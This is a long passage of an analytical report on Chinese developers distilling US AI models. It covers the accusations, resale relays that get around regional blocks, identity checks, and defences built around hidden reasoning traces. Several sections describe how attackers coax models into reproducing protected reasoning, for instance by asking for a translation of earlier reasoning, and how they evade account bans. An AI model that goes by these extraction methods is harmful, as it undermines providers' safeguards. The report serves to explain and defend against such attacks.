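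| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba figures can't be added together because they overlap. Of the 45 days in the June count, 36 also fall within the September count, so Anthropic probably counted most of the 28.8 million exchanges again. If it used the same method both times, Alibaba's total from 22 April to the end of July was between 151 million and 180 million exchanges.

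On the same assumption, the pace rose steeply. The June figure works out to 640,000 exchanges a day. At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September figure must have come in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million. But some of the apparent growth may be earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only after writing to the senators.

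The five September counts add up to about 190 million, which news reports have rounded to nearly 200 million. The total leaves out two of the seven companies, MiniMax and the computer-vision company SenseTime, for which Anthropic gave no figures. It also combines periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek sent its 12.1 million requests in two weeks, at more than three times the average daily rate of Moonshot, which sent 23 million over a longer period.

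Exchanges, each a single request and response, also don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. A coding agent can send dozens of requests for a single task. Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period and used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba's staff also used Claude for their own AI research, and it is unclear how much of that work the count includes.

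Even so, the volumes are far larger than a distiller needs. If one in a hundred of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges became a training example, Alibaba would have about 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its six smaller models. Berkeley researchers studying imitation of ChatGPT in 2023 needed only 6,000 examples to copy one narrow skill, so even Google's 100,000 queries and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful if the prompts were well chosen.

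### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic said that it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same groups on their own platforms. The details differed from case to case:

- DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns, with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers.
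- Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The requests also looked designed to produce training data. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria. It also asked for politically safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. An ordinary customer might occasionally do any of these things, but would have little reason to do them tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts.

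According to the September report, Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and it saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools.

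Some of the relayed requests contained information that the senders would not knowingly have given to a US company. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked what he thought was Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed working passwords. Requests like these are hard to explain unless someone was forwarding a Chinese service's traffic.

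Xiaomi, better known for its phones, saved conversations between users and its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect these conversations, because most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but a company might offer a free trial for many other reasons.

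Anthropic's case against MiniMax in September was also more circumstantial. Anthropic said that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a service reselling access to US models. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, which Anthropic took as a sign that MiniMax had built it to harvest conversations.

Anthropic has not released the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check its attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and therefore makes the controls look less effective than they are. These interests are a reason to treat Anthropic's conclusions with caution, but its descriptions of the traffic are specific, and OpenAI reported some of the same methods.

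### The US government's accusations

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. He also argued that abilities gained this way might not last as companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

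The most detailed official document is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

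The advisory and Anthropic's September report name five of the same companies. The advisory also names StepFun, and Anthropic's report also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is some evidence for the claims, but probably weaker evidence than two independent investigations would provide, since US companies share information about distillation with the authorities. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the US models and the skills that each company had copied, but didn't explain how they knew.

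The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of those US models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions, which DeepSeek released under the same names.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Release | DeepSeek versions it could have helped to train |
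|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | All, including the original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The March 2025 update of V3, at the earliest |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | The May 2025 update of R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025); the R1 update came only six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025), or V3.1 in about two weeks |
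| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2 |

(The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not sold models under those names, and the agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.)

The later versions make the list possible, but the dates still don't fit. DeepSeek could not have distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because all three came out in August or September. Either the agencies gave the wrong end date or they merged several periods of activity into one list. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, gives some other support for distillation into a later version. It notes that some AI developers suspected the mid-2025 update of R1 of drawing on Gemini.

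The list adds very little evidence about the original R1. Only two models on it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were clearly available in time, and neither writes the long reasoning traces R1 became known for. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, which did reason at length and was on sale while DeepSeek was developing R1. That fits DeepSeek's statement that R1 did not copy OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it doesn't rule out other uses of OpenAI's models, such as writing ordinary answers for fine-tuning.

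The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excluded the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure does leave out a great deal, including the cost of earlier research. But the fees for distilled data need not be large, since a billion tokens cost $10,000 at a price of $10 per million.

The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The White House has also accused Moonshot of copying Fable to make K3, and Moonshot has denied it.

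Anthropic, which makes Fable, did not confirm this in its own report that month. It wrote that only one of the cases it covered, an illicit distillation case, had involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which wanted to copy the model's hacking skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. In the Moonshot case, Anthropic said the great majority of relayed customer requests had gone to Opus.

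The agencies could still be right. They may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, and Moonshot could have bought Fable conversations from resellers without contacting Anthropic. But Anthropic, which can see Fable's traffic and had strong reason to publicise such a case, has not reported one. The claim about K3 is therefore less well supported than the claim that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs.

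Moonshot's list of teacher models also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights. Anyone may download that model and train on its outputs, so using it is different from getting around the restrictions on Claude. The advisory's long lists of names therefore make unauthorised distillation look somewhat more extensive than it is.

China's foreign ministry replied the next day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She attributed China's AI progress to scientific self-reliance and open cooperation. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, pointed out that the ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about individual companies. Stan also knew of no company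 that had rebutted the specific claims.

### What Chinese documents describe

In November 2026, Reuters published a review, which AsiaOne carried, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Chinese authors were describing their own work, so this evidence doesn't depend on US companies' logs. For example, researchers in Shanghai described training a Qwen model on answers from o1.

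In another example, Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They then trained a smaller model on the plans to do the same job. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

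The review also found that Chinese companies were developing software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the training material. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contained no instruction to distil American models. The agencies' statement about government awareness may still be accurate, but official support for a common technique doesn't show that officials ordered or approved the use of fraudulent accounts.

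These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have openly trained models on the outputs of US models. But the papers mostly concern smaller or specialised models and don't establish what went into the companies' leading ones. The Shanghai team's total of 10,750 examples is also far below Anthropic's counts.

### From collected outputs to a released model

The claim that Chinese developers collected outputs from US models on a large scale is well supported. OpenAI and Anthropic each described the collection from their own records, including accounts associated with particular employees, and three US agencies have made the same charge. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne, and Beijing's public replies have not disputed the traffic that Anthropic and the agencies described. Anthropic may have attributed some accounts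 to the wrong company, since several developers used the same resellers. For example, requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed through some of the accounts that Alibaba was using. Such errors would change how much of the collection is attributed to each company, but not the conclusion that it took place.

The evidence that developers trained on Claude's outputs is strongest where they also used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, then used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see part of the training process. Alibaba's engineers used Claude to develop training infrastructure, which may be how Anthropic concluded that Claude's outputs had helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic did not explain how it had identified those versions.

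In other cases, the evidence linking a campaign to a released model is mostly its timing and purpose. Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and it saw Zhipu target hacking skills shortly before the release of GLM 5.3. A developer that pays for millions of carefully designed answers presumably intends to use them, but it might discard many, use some only to test its models, or save them for a later version.

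The claims about R1 and Kimi K3 are weaker, although they have drawn much of the attention. The public evidence on R1 is suspicious API traffic in 2024, the model sometimes calling itself ChatGPT, and an official list of teacher models, most of which did not yet exist. For K3, the agencies assert a link to Fable that Moonshot denies and Anthropic has not described. Either model may have been trained on the outputs of US models, but the developers' training records would be much better evidence than anything now public.

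## Regional blocking of model access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide which countries they serve, and none officially serves mainland China. This regional blocking has not prevented distillation by Chinese developers, although a company that cannot become a customer should be unable to collect a model's answers. OpenAI began blocking Chinese API traffic in July 2024, and Microsoft's researchers noticed the suspicious collection of OpenAI's data that autumn.

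### What a provider can check

A provider has to infer where a customer is. A request's internet address usually indicates the country, but a user can borrow a foreign address through a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through a server elsewhere, so providers ask for more information. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's study of the resale market, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Anthropic requires a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Anthropic may also ask for an identity document, and it has rules about who owns a corporate customer.

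| Check | What it can establish | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where the request last came from | Anyone whose requests pass through a server abroad |
| Phone number and payment card | That the account holder has foreign ones | Customers of a reseller who has both |
| Photo ID and live selfie | That a real person opened or confirmed the account | Anyone who uses the account afterwards |
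| Company ownership | Who controls a registered business | A company that conceals its parent |

All four checks concern the account holder, who may not be the person or company asking the questions.

### From OpenAI's 2024 block to identity checks

OpenAI had never officially supported China, but for a while it enforced that policy lightly. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI blocked requests when it detected a VPN but appears to have answered many others from unsupported countries. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that it would start blocking API traffic from those countries on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the countries affected.

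A block based on location doesn't stop a Chinese company from signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars organisations controlled from countries such as China, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A Singapore firm with a 60% owner in Shanghai therefore may not use Claude, even if all its staff live in Singapore.

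Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that the companies might use Claude for military purposes or distil it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, noted that large technology groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could lose access under the rule.

Google publishes a list of the places where developers may use the Gemini API, and mainland China is not on it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as restricted or unavailable there.

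Anthropic tightened its checks several times in 2026:

- In February it announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.
- In April it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI service to go this far.
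- In July, after reports that ByteDance and the payments company Ant Group had got around the ban, it expanded its detection systems and closed more accounts.
- By September its systems could demand proof of identity from any account that showed signs of resale or of use in an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

According to the July reports, the ownership rule had not stopped Chinese firms from using Claude through subsidiaries. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described access through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* named Microsoft's Azure as one of those services. The claims came from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes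 loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

### Why the blocks leak

Many Chinese users reach US models through transfer stations. These are resellers that hold a pool of accounts, give each customer a separate key, and relay requests through servers abroad. The US provider sees the reseller's server and account but not the customer.

The business of reselling Claude access in China is large and fairly open. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for eight days and confirmed 10,867 relay servers, a count that later passed 80,000. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the first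 10,867 were spread over 457 networks and that no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Pressure on one or two hosts would therefore remove only a small part of the supply.

Most customers of unofficial resellers are probably not distilling models. Qian found professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code accompanying 92 papers from two major 2024 conferences and found that 21 projects had used at least one such reseller. A wider search found 187 papers that had relied on 17 of these services, and most of their authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

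Qian reports that resold access can cost as little as 10% of the official rate, partly because resellers split flat-price subscriptions among several users and partly because some of the accounts are fraudulent. The blocks have therefore made access less reliable for Chinese users but not more expensive. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese AI companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

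Some of the leakage involves legitimate businesses. Cloud companies sell access to other developers' models, and aggregators offer many models through one account. Both know their customers but may pass on requests without saying who sent them. The three agencies warned that some aggregators remove this information automatically. The agencies also found that distillers' software switches to another route when a provider blocks the one in use.

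Customers of a transfer station can't be sure which model they are getting. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections at three resellers with a method that identifies a model from its answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. A developer that distils through a careless reseller may be paying to copy a weaker model, although the agencies say that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect.

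### Telling a distiller from a busy customer

High request volume alone is weak evidence of distillation. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio sent about 2.36 million messages to Claude in two weeks through Chinese resellers. Anthropic found that the studio was running fake profiles on dating apps, which broke several rules but did not involve distillation. Legitimate coding tools and customer-service systems can also send huge numbers of requests.

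Distillers can also spread their requests thinly. Anthropic's September figures include enough detail to work out averages for three of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

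An average of 850 requests a day is heavy use, but a programmer running several AI agents might reach it. Six a day is fewer than many people send to a chatbot. A per-account usage limit strict enough to catch the Moonshot traffic would also catch most ordinary customers.

The content of the requests is more revealing. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide "complete and transparent reasoning". A single prompt like this could be ordinary use, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill suggest that someone is building a training set. A normal company's requests tend to follow its work, with repeated documents, unfinished tasks and changes of subject.

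The three agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and individual accounts that process as much text as a large company.

A provider must link accounts before it can see a pattern across them. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing, for example, linked DeepSeek's accounts. Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation before it acts, so that it can remove them all at once. Banning accounts one by one would show the operator which ones had been detected and leave the rest working.

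Accounts that share a transfer station, or relay, are easier to link to each other, but their activity is harder to attribute because one relay may serve a distiller, a university laboratory and a hobbyist at the same time. One network that Anthropic found managed over 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that a relay's presence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling.

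A network observer can conclude little from traffic data like Team Cymru's. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API over eight days and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. Markovic says this could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the requests or the replies. The traffic could equally come from programmers, because coding tools resend long files and conversations with every request. If the replies were all plain text, 1.4 gigabytes would be roughly 350 million tokens, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models.

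### Why providers share signals

A distiller that divides its work among several providers can look harmless to each of them. In one campaign, Zhipu used another US company's model to solve hacking challenges and Claude mainly to grade the answers. The other company would have seen someone practising security exercises and Anthropic someone marking them, but the two sets of logs together showed a system for producing training data.

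When one provider identifies a relay or a stolen payment card, it can also tell other providers, which can then check their own customers for it. Anthropic says it shares such technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and Team Cymru gave the relay addresses it found to the affected AI companies. The three agencies want aggregators to take part too. An aggregator may be the only business that can tell that requests to several models came from a single customer.

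This can help only to a limited extent. Addresses and accounts go out of date quickly, and companies have commercial and privacy reasons not to share customers' conversations, which are often the best evidence of distillation. A customer wrongly flagged by one provider can also lose access to several.

### How quickly banned accounts return

When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Qian estimates that suppliers can replace a banned account within hours. Different businesses provide the accounts, the foreign phone numbers and the relay service, so if one is shut down, the others can still supply the business that replaces it.

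Four of the 17 reseller services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. But individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and they can easily reopen under another name.

Bans may still do more damage than this suggests. An operator loses whatever it paid for the accounts, and a long collection run may stop halfway. If the operator replaces the accounts in bulk, the provider also gets new evidence of how they are connected. Anthropic puts the number of banned accounts in the tens of thousands, but this count is a weak measure of success because it rises both when detection improves and when fraud becomes more common.

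A better measure is how much useful data distillers obtain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that the amount had fallen by around 90 to 99%. But the drop came from new limits on access to Claude's reasoning, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains, not from keeping Chinese users out.

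### What blocking costs

Regional blocking also affects people who have done nothing wrong. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned a developer in 2024 about traffic from an unsupported region. After several inquiries, OpenAI's support staff said that about 5% of the developer's traffic came from China or Hong Kong, apparently because of an app running on the network company Cloudflare's servers. The developer had several API keys and could not tell which one the traffic was using.

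Even an accurate detector flags many innocent customers on a large service. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new anti-distillation system below 0.1%, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (Yang [杨], 2026). If 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches them all with a 0.1% false-positive rate will also flag 999 innocent customers, about half of everyone it flags. A provider can reduce the harm by asking flagged customers for identification before banning them, as Anthropic now does.

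Identity checks require people to hand over documents and images of their faces, which some legitimate users will refuse or be unable to do. Qian describes a trade in verified identities, in which agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks for someone else. Criminals could reuse those people's documents and face images for financial fraud. Her account of the recruitment relies partly on informal conversations, so the scale is uncertain, but similar markets grew up around earlier identity schemes.

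The policy also excludes many scientists. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had military uses.

Blocking also costs the providers money. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had told the Financial Times the ownership rule would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". That was a few per cent of Anthropic's sales, which were then running at about $5 billion a year. Some of the lost customers presumably came back through resellers, often on shared subscriptions that cost Anthropic more to serve than they bring in.

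Blocking access may strengthen Chinese competitors in the longer term. When OpenAI announced its 2024 block, Alibaba and Zhipu immediately invited developers to switch to their models, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and Baidu made an offer to former OpenAI users. RTÉ says the absence of OpenAI's products in China spurred the growth of domestic models. This is plausible because customers give an AI company revenue and real requests to learn from.

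But the US companies are only partly responsible for that absence. China blocks many foreign internet services and requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so Chinese developers would have had a protected home market anyway. The busy trade in Claude access two years later suggests that many programmers still preferred US models to Chinese ones.

Regional blocking also leaves providers knowing less about who uses their models. If a Chinese company could buy access openly, the provider would know who it was and could watch for distillation. A blocked company that uses a transfer station is harder to identify. But open sales would also give a distiller a stable, high-volume connection, and it could still claim to be doing something else. Providers have evidently decided that this risk outweighs the benefit of knowing who their users are.

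### Buying answers from permitted customers

A regional block controls who may ask a model questions. It has no hold on the answers once a permitted customer has them.

Anyone who runs an app, an aggregator or a relay can save the conversations that pass through it and sell them. The provider sees only normal requests from real users. The buyer never opens an account, so the provider has no address to check, identity to verify or account to ban. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that third-party conversations are much harder to control.

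The conversations that SenseTime bought came from intermediaries like these. Anthropic says that operators of transfer stations often save exchanges without their users' knowledge. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their profit by selling these records rather than access. She could not verify how common this is, but she found several collections of Claude's reasoning outputs, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

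The blocks may even have helped create this supply, because they push ordinary Chinese programmers towards resellers, which can record thousands of hours of real work with Claude. Such records are in some ways better for training a coding model than a distiller's own prompts, since they include realistic problems and show whether the user accepted the answer.

A developer that buys transcripts can't choose the questions, so it may get plenty of programming and very little of some other skill it wants. It also can't check that the answers came from the model the seller named. Nor can it use transcripts to grade the student model's new attempts. If it wants a US model to do the grading, it still needs working accounts, and blocking and detection can still interfere with those.

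## Hidden reasoning and altered outputs as defences

A provider decides what its answers contain, though it cannot take them back once a customer has them. It can leave out the reasoning trace, which is often the most useful part for training, or change the text so that a student model learns less from it. Both measures also work against a distiller that never opens an account and instead buys other people's conversations.

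### Why the working teaches more than the answer

Suppose a developer wants a student model to learn multiplication from the example 47 × 36. If the student sees only the answer, 1,692, it has to get from question to result in one step. Training on that answer can make those digits more probable for this problem but does little to help with others. A reasoning trace might show that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the total is 1,692. A weak student may already get each of these steps right nine times in ten, which gives it a 73% chance of getting all three right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It mainly needs to learn to split the problem up, which it can then do with other multiplications.

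A full reasoning trace contains wrong turns and checks that even a well-explained solution usually leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the copying of reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of distillation. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI tested student models on programming and defensive security tasks and found that those trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. The gap remained after the students received some reinforcement learning, so a small amount of trial and error did not make up for the detail missing from the summaries.

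### From o1 to summaries

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but withheld the full text. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025 with R1, which displayed its whole reasoning trace before each answer. Anyone who downloaded the weights could generate as many traces as they liked. For a few months US companies also became more open. OpenAI gave users fuller summaries, Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7, and Google showed Gemini's. By mid-2025 Google and Anthropic had switched to summaries for their newest models.

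Hiding the traces did not end suspicion that competitors were getting them. Interconnects describes OpenAI's 2025 complaint as an accusation that DeepSeek had taken reasoning traces by "jailbreaking" the API, or wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. OpenAI's public statement made a weaker claim, and DeepSeek denies copying any traces.

### How much a summary gives away

In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of student models trained on full and summarised traces from Claude Opus 4.8. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which a program tests each attempted fix. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by Xu (许).

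The student trained only on summaries failed 28.2% of the 500 problems, compared with 19.6% for the other student, a difference of about 43 problems. That is a substantial handicap for a company trying to match a frontier model. But the summary-trained student still scored 89% as high as the other, so hiding the full traces did not prevent it from programming well.

The two scores don't show how much of that ability came from the summaries, because that depends on how good the student was to begin with. Here are three possible starting points:

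| Score before distillation | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

If the student started at 40%, the summaries taught it most of what the full traces could, but if it started at 70%, they taught it very little.

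Programming skills may also be hard to protect from distillation. When Claude works on a customer's software, its commands and edits run on the customer's computer, so Anthropic can't hide them. The sequence of searches, edits and tests is a rough record of how the model tackled the problem. Showing only a summary of the reasoning might hinder a student model more in mathematics, where nearly all the work happens in the reasoning.

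### Protecting the hidden text

Hiding a reasoning trace takes more than leaving it out of the reply, because the model may need it again. In many API conversations, the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, and a reasoning model works better if that includes its earlier reasoning. According to a notice to developers, Anthropic returns this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer stores and sends back but cannot read.

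Distillers have looked for ways around this. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes a campaign against OpenAI's models that began by early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get them to reproduce the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that researchers have also recovered protected traces from commercial APIs.

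Anthropic's main technical response is preserved thinking. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, the system ties each thinking block to the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and every earlier message in the conversation. If a developer changes any of these, the API returns an error. The developer can choose to drop the affected blocks so that the request goes through, but Claude then has to continue without that part of its reasoning.

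Xu reports that Anthropic introduced preserved thinking with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, for API accounts created after 31 August 2026. Older Claude models cannot read the newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rules should stop a distiller from sharing a reasoning block across a network of accounts and repeatedly trying to extract its contents.

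A user can also try to persuade the model to write out its reasoning in an ordinary answer. Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier to catch this, a program that sorts exchanges into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, it has blocked attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language.

Two-stage systems usually run all traffic through a quick check that uses little compute, then examine the suspicious part more carefully. If the quick check wrongly flagged 2% of innocent requests, and the careful one wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the system would block 0.08% of innocent requests. Anthropic's actual rate is below 0.1%, close to that of its safeguards against helping people develop biological weapons.

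Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning now also get stricter usage limits. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Without this charge, a distiller could keep testing new wordings for free. Customers also pay when Anthropic blocks their requests by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a developer who sends a million ordinary requests would pay for about 1,000 refusals.

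OpenAI has built similar defences. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described its use of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei explains that if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also look for hidden reasoning in the text that a model sends to outside tools.

OpenAI measured its progress with a red-teaming benchmark, in which testers act as attackers. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A distiller using those methods would need about 270 times as many attempts to extract each reasoning trace, and would be much easier to notice. But the benchmark contains only attacks that OpenAI's testers knew about.

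### What the 90 to 99% fall measures

Anthropic said that real distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before (a fall of 90 to 99%), according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

If one in a hundred of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude was useful, a fall of the same proportion would cut its collection from about 1.5 million training examples to between 15,000 and 150,000. That is far fewer than DeepSeek used to distil R1 and probably too few to copy a broad range of skills, but it could still be plenty to copy a narrow one.

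The figure includes only extraction that Anthropic detects, and it covers only reasoning. Distillers can still train on Claude's final answers and summaries or use Claude to grade a student model's work.

The evidence is also early, as Anthropic said when it published the figure on 12 October, six weeks after the cut-off date for preserved thinking. Distillers had little time to respond, so the fall mostly shows that the defences work against methods that predate them. They have not yet been tested against a long campaign by a well-funded laboratory that has studied them and designed its requests to get around them.

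Xu reports that Anthropic also gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million, although providers charge less for input than for output. Anthropic pointed out that other companies have the same incentive to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers.

### Antidistillation sampling

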